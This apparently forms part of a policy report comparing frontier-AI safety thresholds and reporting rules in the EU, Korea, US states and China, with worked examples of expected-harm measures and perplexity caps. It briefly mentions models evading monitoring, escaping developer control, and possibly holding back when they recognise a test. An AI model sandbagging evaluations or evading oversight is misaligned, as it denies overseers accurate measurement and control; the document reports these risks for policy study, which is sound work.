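Even without sudden orders like the one of June 2026, a developer that sells one model worldwide has to satisfy several sets of thresholds at once. For the largest developers, the burden seems to have been modest so far. Most late launches in Europe were due to data protection law rather than safety thresholds, and one safety framework can cover much of what the EU and the American states require. The differences are harder on smaller firms. They also leave gaps, since people can often use a model in places where its developer never launched it.

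### Three invented models under four sets of rules

Suppose three firms each offer a general-purpose chatbot to the public worldwide. Alder used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train its model and has $2 billion in annual revenue. Birch used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and has $200 million in annual revenue. Cedar used as much compute as Birch and has $5 billion in annual revenue.

| | Alder (4 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion) | Birch (3 × 10^26 FLOP, $200 million) | Cedar (3 × 10^26 FLOP, $5 billion) |
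|---|---|---|---|
| EU | All systemic-risk duties, unless it successfully contests them | Same as Alder | Same as Alder |
| Korea | Transparency duties only | Transparency duties, and safety duties if the model also meets the criteria on technology and risk | Same as Birch |
| California | None | Basic report at release, incident reports | Birch's duties, plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
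| China | Security assessment and filing before launch | Same as Alder | Same as Alder |

The EU's scope threshold doesn't depend on revenue, so Birch has the same duties as a company 25 times its size. Its maximum fine is also a larger share of its revenue. Three per cent of Birch's annual revenue is only $6 million, so the alternative limit of €15 million applies, which is more than 7% of that revenue.

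In California, Alder has no duties even though it earns ten times as much as Birch. Birch's report at release contains little about safety. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires such things as the release date, the model's supported languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the firm. Only Cedar has to publish what it knows about catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another schedule it chooses, Cedar must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of the model.

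Korea may also require a foreign firm without a Korean office to have a local representative. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, this applies if the firm's total revenue was at least $662 million in the previous year, or if its AI services brought in at least $6.6 million. Alder and Cedar meet the total revenue threshold, and Birch would meet the one for AI services if a thirtieth of its revenue came from them. In China all three firms have to file, whatever their compute or revenue.

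### One accident and several deadlines

Now suppose an agent running on Cedar's model makes an error while operating a chemical plant, causing an explosion that kills 12 people and does $300 million of damage. The table shows the main reporting rules for such an accident, assuming Cedar has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

| Place | What would make it reportable | Who receives the report | Deadline |
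|---|---|---|---|
| EU | One death | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 10 days |
| California | A death or injury from loss of control of the model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours |

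In the EU, Cedar must report the explosion, and the deadline shortens to two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the deadline runs from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. Cedar must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

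In California, Cedar may not have to report. Twelve deaths and $300 million are well below the state's thresholds for a catastrophe, although serious injuries also count, so 39 badly injured survivors would bring the total above 50. Even then, Cedar would have to report only if the harm had one of the causes listed in the statute, and ordinary operating error is not one of them. If the agent had escaped Cedar's control, a single injury would have been enough to require a report. The statute does not define loss of control, so Cedar's lawyers would have to decide whether an agent that misread a pressure gauge was out of control.

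In all three states, a company must alert the police or another suitable public safety body within 24 hours if a reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For less urgent incidents, CSIS lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day limit, but Levi and colleagues say its limit is 72 hours, the same as New York's.

Korea's safety rules would apply to the accident only if the ministry counted the model as high-performance AI. In that case, the ministry's grace period might not protect Cedar, because it has an exception for serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration. China's generative AI rules mostly cover content, so Cedar would probably have to look to the country's general laws on industrial accidents and cybersecurity.

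One explosion could therefore require a developer to file four differently worded reports in the West, or only the European one. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would replace the state reports with a single report due within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. The plant explosion would probably still go unreported under the bill, because it involved no theft, deception or escape.

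### Where nine frameworks agree

CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine ways of governing frontier models: six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the commitments companies made in Seoul, and a transparency proposal by Anthropic. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and reduce them. All but Anthropic's proposal also include security measures against theft.

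The nine differ much more on which models and harms to cover. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimates, as of May 2026, of three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold would cover all of them, while the states' threshold would cover only the three largest, which came from xAI and OpenAI. Brookings, by contrast, estimated that five to eight companies met California's criteria. Outsiders evidently have trouble applying even the simplest threshold, because they have to guess how much compute a developer used.

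The main difference in the harms covered is again that the EU includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law.

CSIS attributes the agreement to the people involved. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's vetoed 2024 bill and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU's Code, and the same few companies lobbied everywhere. This makes the agreement weaker evidence of a global consensus. Six of the nine texts come from states that borrowed from one another, and none comes from Korea or China. Korea's duties to assess and reduce risks would fit the pattern fairly well, but China's binding rules would fit only loosely.

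The nine agree on the points that are easiest for companies to accept. CSIS found that an early version of New York's law would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, and that the legislature dropped this provision. Lawmakers added and removed third-party testing in several bills. The nine agree that a company should have a framework, but this does little to settle when the framework should require the company to stop.

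### What a developer can do about the differences

A developer can try to meet the strictest rule everywhere. This mostly works among Western jurisdictions, because none of them forbids what another requires. A company can keep its records for the longest period any law sets, report every incident within the shortest deadline and have an auditor check the whole framework. But no single jurisdiction is strictest on everything. The EU has the strictest rules for most harms, Illinois has the strictest for compulsory audits, and New York and Illinois require most reports sooner than California does.

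This approach doesn't work for China's political rules. Few users elsewhere would accept a model that declined the questions it must decline in China, so a company serving both groups would need a separate version.

A developer can also vary its product by region, which works for rules about how a service looks. For example, Korea expects clearer labels on AI-generated images that users can download than on text inside a chat window, and a developer can switch these labels on for Korean users. Regional versions are a poor way to control dangerous abilities, though. If Cedar gave only EU users strong filters against hacking, a criminal in Brazil could use the version with weaker filters to attack a hospital in Belgium.

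A developer can also leave a market. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that supplies its model to other firms can stay outside the EU rules if it clearly and unequivocally prohibits distribution and use in the EU. Anyone who ignores the ban and puts the model into a European product legally becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

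Most often, developers have simply launched later in Europe, or held a product back until the legal position was clearer.

### Why some models reached Europe late

Some developers have withheld or delayed products in particular markets. In 2024 Meta decided against an EU release of a version of its Llama model that could handle images as well as text. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video tool Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the UK more than a month after its launch elsewhere. It also listed delayed products from Google, Microsoft and Apple.

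The best evidence on how often models reach some countries late or not at all comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

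Few of these delays kept Europeans from the most capable model of the time. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked first on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could use it through its programming interface from the first day.

GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law, which limits how companies can use personal data, including for training. Products that handle images, sound or live video faced more trouble than text products. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

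A model could pass every safety test and still launch late in Europe because its developer was unsure whether it could legally train on Europeans' photographs. A global agreement on bioweapons tests would not prevent that delay. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, wrote that data protection rules were stalling AI adoption. That claim goes further than the GovAI study, which counted launches and did not measure how much Europeans use AI.

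The study takes its reasons for the delays from public sources, including company statements, and companies may rather blame a regulator than admit that a product was not ready. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, many European policymakers believe that American firms have slowed launches to make a political point. The study also ends in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Now that it can, safety rules may well delay launches.

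Meta's decision also shows that a developer can be treated differently under similar laws. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that the company released its image-reading model in the UK, although British data protection law is similar to the EU's. GovAI thinks the EU was the harder market because its regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and were slower to explain how they applied to AI. If that is right, two countries could adopt the same safety threshold and a developer could still find it much harder to release a model in one of them, depending on how officials answer its questions.

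By 2026 the pattern had changed. GovAI found no delayed public releases in the EU or the UK in the first five months of the year. Developers released several models only to selected organisations, and the US order in June then cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. GovAI suggests that US security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

### Why regional limits leak

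Limits on where a company launches a model work only if people elsewhere cannot get it and nothing goes wrong before the launch. Open-weight models fail the first condition, because a developer has no practical way to enforce a ban on European use once it has posted a model for download. Under the rule that Arnold & Porter describes, the legal duties pass to whoever brings the model into a European product, which might be a ten-person firm with no means of testing whether the model helps with nerve agents. The rule doesn't cover a criminal who runs the model at home, because he is not a provider.

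Remote access is easier to control, since the developer can check payment details and block connections from certain countries. But users can disguise their location or go through a reseller, and in June Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. Even a perfect block would protect a region only from misuse by its own residents. If a developer withheld a model with strong hacking abilities from Europe, European security teams could not use it, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against European targets.

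The other gap arises before launch, when developers use their newest models internally for months, often with fewer safeguards. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, in which the company found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Choosing where to launch that model could not have prevented the break-in.

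Whether the EU's rules cover such models is unsettled. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover them. It also examines the objections, in particular the Act's exemption for scientific research and development. The exemption is hard to interpret, and a company could argue that any internal use of an AI model to build a better one is research.

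The American states have clearer rules on internal use than the EU. California requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. From January, New York will also require summaries of their assessments of this risk every three months, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's briefing. The companies write the assessments themselves, and the states keep the summaries confidential. Still, a developer that considered only the EU's rules because it assumed they were the strictest could miss these requirements.

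### How expensive is divergence?

There are few good figures on what frontier developers spend to comply with different laws, and most complaints that include numbers concern other firms. In a survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, and 60% had made no such changes. The main reasons for the changes were data handling and safety checks. These firms build products, often on other companies' models, so their answers show little about what Cedar would pay.

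There is stronger evidence that one framework can serve several laws. METR compared twelve companies' frameworks with the EU's Code and California's law and found the same components in most of them, such as capability thresholds and security for model weights. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford comparison that also found a great deal of alignment between company frameworks and the Code. California makes this overlap easier to use by accepting a release report that forms part of a longer document, such as the "system card" that developers already publish with a new model. Its officials must also consider international standards when they recommend changes to the state's definitions each year.

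But one framework rarely meets every jurisdiction's requirements. The EU's Code requires every signatory to examine manipulation as a risk, but only two of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, listed it. The other companies would need extra tests for Europe. Anthropic's separate compliance document for California suggests that lawyers see some danger in using the same text for every regulator. California requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a generous promise written for the EU could become a legal obligation in California.

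For Cedar, all this probably means a few dozen more staff and some duplicated reports, which a company with $5 billion in revenue can afford. Birch would notice the cost more, because the EU would require it to test for the same four risks with a twenty-fifth of the revenue, and the tests cost no less for a smaller firm.

Differences between national rules also cost developers little at the moment, partly because the Western laws let developers define their own capability thresholds, so Cedar can run one set of biology experiments and send the results to every regulator. If the EU, Korea and the United States each wrote its own threshold for bioweapons help, with its own test subjects and comparison tools, Cedar might have to repeat months of laboratory work for each one. The cost of national thresholds would then depend on whether regulators could accept one another's measurements.

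## Is there a measure of harm that every country could use?

Regulators can rely on one another's measurements only if they measure the same thing. The EU, Korea and three American states already share one quantity, training compute, but it is a poor guide to harm. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues published the most detailed attempt so far to find a better measure. They looked for common thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, and found workable tests for all but biological weapons.

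### Why training compute drifts away from danger

Epoch AI estimates that about eighteen models had passed the EU's compute threshold by May 2026, and that three of them had also passed the Korean and American threshold. The capabilities of models on either side of these thresholds change from year to year.

One cause is that training keeps getting more efficient. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold gain per year as an illustration. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year would take about 3 × 10^25 next year, below the Korean and American thresholds. Two years after that, it would take less than 4 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold too.

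Distillation has a similar effect, because a count of the new model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from.

A model's ability also depends on how much computation its user pays for. The UK AI Security Institute tests AI agents on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. Anterola and colleagues cite results in which the same models got up to 59% further with 100 million tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes) than with 10 million, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model is therefore more dangerous when a criminal can spend more on running it, even though its training compute is the same.

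Compute can still serve as a first filter, but regulators need another measure to decide which models are dangerous.

### Expected harm as a common unit

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues propose to measure the harm that society should expect in a year. For each kind of attack they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

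They do this for a world with AI and a world without it, take the difference, and add up the differences for all kinds of attack to get the harm that AI adds. They then multiply that sum by a factor for how openly the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers and 2 for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can copy such a model freely and remove its safeguards.

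The formula would let regulators compare company thresholds that now have little in common. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much expected harm a model adds. A tester could use the formula to convert an ability into an amount of harm and then compare the two companies' thresholds.

### A worked example with ransomware

The calculation for cyberattacks starts from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year without AI. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated this figure by combining a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and global spending on cybersecurity. Their 90% confidence interval is $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so a threshold based on reported crime would probably be far too lenient.

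Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. Ransomware against large companies accounts for a fifth of it:

- **Without AI:** 50,000 attempts × 50% success × $4 million = $100 billion.
- **Extra attempts with AI:** 5,000 attempts × 60% success × $4 million = $12 billion.

The 5,000 comes from assuming that a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would increase the number of attempts by a tenth. The 60% comes from the simulated corporate network, where Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten tries. Repeating the same steps for the other nine kinds of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion a year.

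Most of this total doesn't depend on the test. A model that failed the simulated attack every time would still score $49.9 billion, which comes from phishing, email fraud and other high-volume crime, where the number of extra attempts and their success rates are assumed.

The calculation also leaves out factors that would raise or lower the total. It counts only additional attempts, but if AI raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion from ransomware alone. It also excludes what defenders gain from AI. If better defences cancelled three-quarters of the added high-volume crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

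The table shows how the result changes with the baseline and with the way the developer releases the model.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year, $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| The public, through the developer's servers | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
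| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

For vetted customers, the multiplier depends on the attacker. It is 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for a state's agents, who can pose as legitimate customers. All the multipliers are the researchers' assumptions, offered as targets for auditors to check.

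Anterola and colleagues compare these results with $1 billion, the property damage figure in the American state laws. To get below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. But the state laws' figure is for a single incident, and most of the $67.9 billion comes from small crimes that each fall far below it. The paper acknowledges this and treats $1 billion only as a rough guide. A regulator that adopted it as a yearly limit would have to forbid public access even to models that fail the simulated attack every time, and no government has shown any interest in doing that.

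### A test result instead of a dollar figure

The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't need the dollar calculation. A model would trigger extra safeguards if it could complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time, using no more than 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten tries in February. In April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in six.

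OpenAI rated GPT-5.5, released in April, "High" for cyber risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, did better on the same test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The proposed common threshold would have required both companies to act.

The proposal requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run does not decide the matter. But with the method it uses, a single success always meets this requirement, so the check adds nothing. The number of tries matters much more. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have about a one in ten chance of triggering the rule in ten tries and nearly a two in three chance in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number of tries in advance, but a common rule would have to specify that number.

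The rule is also quickly becoming outdated. By September OpenAI had rated its model Astra "Critical", so the leading models have probably all passed this threshold, and regulators now need to distinguish among models far above it. The paper suggests further thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets, but doesn't say what scores would meet them.

### Why there is no number for biology

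For biological weapons, the same formula would use casualties instead of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues could not fill in any of its three quantities. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Cyberattacks, by contrast, are common enough that researchers can use records of real ones to correct a bad estimate.

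They split an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring the agent, enhancing it, formulating it, delivering it and avoiding detection. The chance of success is roughly the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of getting through planning and a one in a million chance of getting through the other five stages. A model that raises the chance of getting through planning to 80% makes a successful attack four times as likely, but the chance of success is still below one in a million. A threshold on the relative increase would stop this model, but a threshold on the absolute chance might not.

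Anterola and colleagues sketch a rule based on the ratio, using a doubling as the example, but they count only help with acquisition, formulation and delivery. Attackers face practical obstacles at these stages that better information does little to remove. However, laboratory automation and biological design tools are reducing these obstacles. Acquisition and delivery can also each happen by several routes, so a calculation that considers only one route understates the danger.

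Existing tests cannot supply the missing numbers. On a virology test of practical laboratory knowledge, the best models score about 52% and experts about 22%, but that doesn't show that a novice with the model could do the work. In Anthropic's trials, which come closer to a whole project, people with Claude Opus 4 wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of people without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just short of Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, a model that recognised the test might have held back, and no outside group can repeat the trials.

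A common measure still lacks a panel of experts to estimate, stage by stage, how much a model helps. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working for the EU on methods of making such estimates. Figures that several governments would accept may take a while to produce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that researchers don't yet agree on what good practice in modelling AI risk looks like. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each, but nobody can draw up a complete list for a general-purpose model. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term.

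### Measuring automated AI research by its speed

AI that automates AI research has no typical attack or victim, so the expected-harm formula does not apply. The worry is that new models would arrive faster than people could understand them or prepare defences, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead.

The companies had already set thresholds of this kind. Anthropic's is twice the normal rate of progress, which the researchers interpret as sustained for a year, and OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for "several months". A year at double speed produces one extra year of progress. If "several" means three, OpenAI's threshold also amounts to one extra year, because three months at five times the normal speed produces fifteen months of progress. The researchers therefore propose a common threshold of at least five times the trend for at least three months. Google DeepMind's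 wording, AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", is loose enough to fit this threshold.

They tried the rule on Mythos Preview, using a version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Mythos Preview scored 161, and 134 days earlier Opus 4.5 had scored 145, a gain of about 44 points a year. Anthropic's models had improved by about 16 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the baseline pair. The newer rate is 2.7 times the baseline rate, well short of five times.

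The result depends heavily on the baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in its index became 90% faster in April 2024. If progress at Anthropic followed the same pattern, a baseline from before that date would be about half as steep, and Mythos Preview would have been almost exactly at the threshold. The comparison is rough because Anthropic and Epoch AI build their indexes from different benchmarks. But either period is a plausible baseline, since Anthropic's policy formerly referred to progress from 2018 to 2024 and OpenAI's refers to 2024.

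The rule has other weaknesses. A company could delay a release to stay under the threshold, unless auditors could see its internal models. Progress might also jump mainly because of a bigger computing budget, not automation. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress deserves extra caution whatever its cause.

### How far apart the companies' words are

Section 1 compared the companies' biological thresholds. Anthropic (April 2026), Google DeepMind (September 2025) and OpenAI (April 2025) worded their thresholds for the other two dangers as follows.

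| Company | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | Double the rate of progress expected without significant AI contributions, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Use of the model has led to progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| OpenAI | "High": automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. "Critical": does so for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | A generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

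Anthropic has issued newer versions of its policy since April, and OpenAI was revising its framework in August. A common threshold would have to remain valid when companies revise their policies, which is a reason to base it on a test rather than on any company's text.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but its separate compliance document grades cyber risks in tiers, as Jackson and colleagues point out in their January paper on cyber thresholds. They also show that a company can be much more specific. One threshold set by Magic, a small developer, is a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Another is met if a gifted computer science undergraduate would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of compute.

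Developers' thresholds are worded most alike in biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that a model becomes dangerous when it gives significant help to people with little scientific training. But it notes that nobody has defined "significant", so each developer uses its own judgement. Developers also measure that help against different baselines. As of May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources available in 2023, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available at the time. As public tools improve, a new model adds less to them, so a developer that compares it with today's tools could find no significant help even though attackers can do far more than they could a few years ago.

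In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, cited by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that many existing models had already crossed its upper biological threshold if the text was read literally. The company did not think this reading matched the risk it had in mind and said it would probably revise the text. A regulator that wrote the same sentence into law would find it much harder to set aside the literal meaning.

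### Would a cap on general ability work better?

In November 2026, OpenAI suggested measuring a model's general ability instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has half the loss of one that always gives it 25%.

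Pachocki put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits that they will not pass until they can better understand and monitor models.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

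Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects efficiency gains. If a developer trains a better model with the same number of operations, perplexity improves while compute stays the same. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason, though not necessarily the right metric.

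Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets them out:

- **It misses later training.** Developers first train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Loss measures only the first stage. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and scored 137 to o3's 149, so a cap would have stopped the weaker model first.
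- **Developers can game it.** They could change the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as able.
- **It could push research in a riskier direction.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

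It is uncertain how much a perplexity cap would slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall. He is not sure the leading closed models behave similarly, but if they do, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a cap but prefer other ways of slowing development.

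Loss per token is also hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. This spreads the same uncertainty about a sentence over more tokens, so an Anthropic model has a lower loss per token than an equally good OpenAI model. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character on one shared text, provided no developer had trained on it.

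Perplexity does not measure harm, because two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they help someone make a pathogen, depending on their training data and safeguards. It would be more useful to governments as a replacement for FLOP in deciding which models to examine. However, they would need access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning, which usually only the developer has.

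### Which dangers could have a common number now

Automated AI research is the risk closest to having a common measure, because three leading companies already base their thresholds for it on the rate of progress. Governments would have to choose an index and a baseline period. The baseline can determine whether a model crosses the threshold, so they should choose it before they know which models would.

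For cyberattacks, governments could adopt a common test now, with the same simulated network, token budget and number of tries. A model would get the same result in Seoul as in Brussels, so each regulator could accept the other's findings. Agreeing on a common limit in dollars will take much longer. Estimates of the baseline damage alone vary by a factor of ten, and a worldwide total would hide how much more exposed some countries are than others.

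Companies' thresholds are worded most alike for biology, but biology has the weakest basis for a number. The useful step is to agree on the details that the companies leave open, such as which tools to compare the model with and how much help counts as significant. Even without a number, that agreement would let governments share the results of expensive laboratory trials.

Anterola and colleagues did not attempt a threshold for manipulation, where governments disagree about what counts as harm in the first place.

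## Why might one global threshold be needed?

A common test would let regulators rely on one another's measurements, but each government could still decide for itself how dangerous a model may be. Supporters of a global threshold want governments to make that decision together. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) gives the usual reasons: the effects of AI easily cross borders, misuse such as a biological attack could threaten many countries at once, and countries may undercut one another's rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists similar reasons and adds that the hardware for frontier models comes from a global supply chain, so a government would struggle to check compliance alone.

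### When the harm falls outside the host country

The country where a developer is based can stop a release everywhere, as the United States did in June. Other governments can only block it in their own markets. If the developer's country counts only its own gains and losses, it will sometimes approve a model that leaves the world worse off.

Suppose a release would bring the host country $10 billion in benefits and the rest of the world $8 billion. The expected harm is $30 billion, of which $6 billion would fall on the host. The host approves the release because it comes out $4 billion ahead. The other countries bear the remaining $24 billion of harm, so they lose $16 billion and the world as a whole loses $12 billion.

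Now suppose the model is more useful abroad, perhaps because it helps hospitals that have few specialists, and the foreign benefit is $25 billion. The host's own figures are the same, so it approves the release again, but this time the decision happens to be right because the world gains $5 billion. If two-fifths of the harm fell on the host instead of a fifth, it would weigh $12 billion of harm against $10 billion of benefit and block the release, and the world would miss out on the $5 billion gain.

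| Billions of dollars | Small benefit abroad | Large benefit abroad | Large benefit abroad, more harm at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the host | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Benefit to other countries | 8 | 25 | 25 |
| Expected harm to the host | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Expected harm to other countries | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| Host's balance | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| World's balance | −12 | +5 | +5 |
| Host's decision | Approves | Approves | Blocks |

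A host that ignored benefits would block even more releases. If its harm standard were $5 billion of expected harm to its own people, it would stop all three, even though both the host and the world would gain from the one in the middle column.

A common floor that counted harm worldwide could stop the release in the left-hand column. It would not correct the mistake in the right-hand column, because any country could still be stricter. An identical rule for every country could correct both mistakes, but only if it weighed worldwide benefits against worldwide harm, and the thresholds now in force are based mostly on harm. The spillover argument therefore supports a floor but only weakly supports an identical rule.

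Other countries could also pay the host not to release a model. In the left-hand column, a release costs them a net $16 billion and gains the host $4 billion, so any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off. But nearly two hundred countries would have to share the payment, and each would prefer the others to pay.

Some hosts also count losses abroad, as California's worldwide definition of catastrophic risk shows. But the EU's law covers only risks within the EU, and foreign victims have few ways to make a host or its companies pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds that liability rules for cross-border AI harm are still poorly developed, and predicts that such harm will become more frequent and severe.

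How much of the harm falls abroad depends on the kind of harm and how people measure it. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if a pandemic spread evenly, about 96% of the deaths would be elsewhere. It produces roughly a quarter of the world's economic output, so its share of the damage from cybercrime is probably much larger. So a host country has more reason to be careful about cyberattacks on its own companies than about a pandemic.

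The example also assumes that somebody knows the expected harm is $30 billion. Estimates for cyberattacks vary tenfold, and there are none for biological weapons. An international body would have the same trouble estimating harm, but it would have a reason to count the harm to people in every country.

### Do rivals push thresholds down?

A company or government that wants strict thresholds may still loosen them for fear that a less careful rival will get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces this idea from economists' older work on patent races to a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

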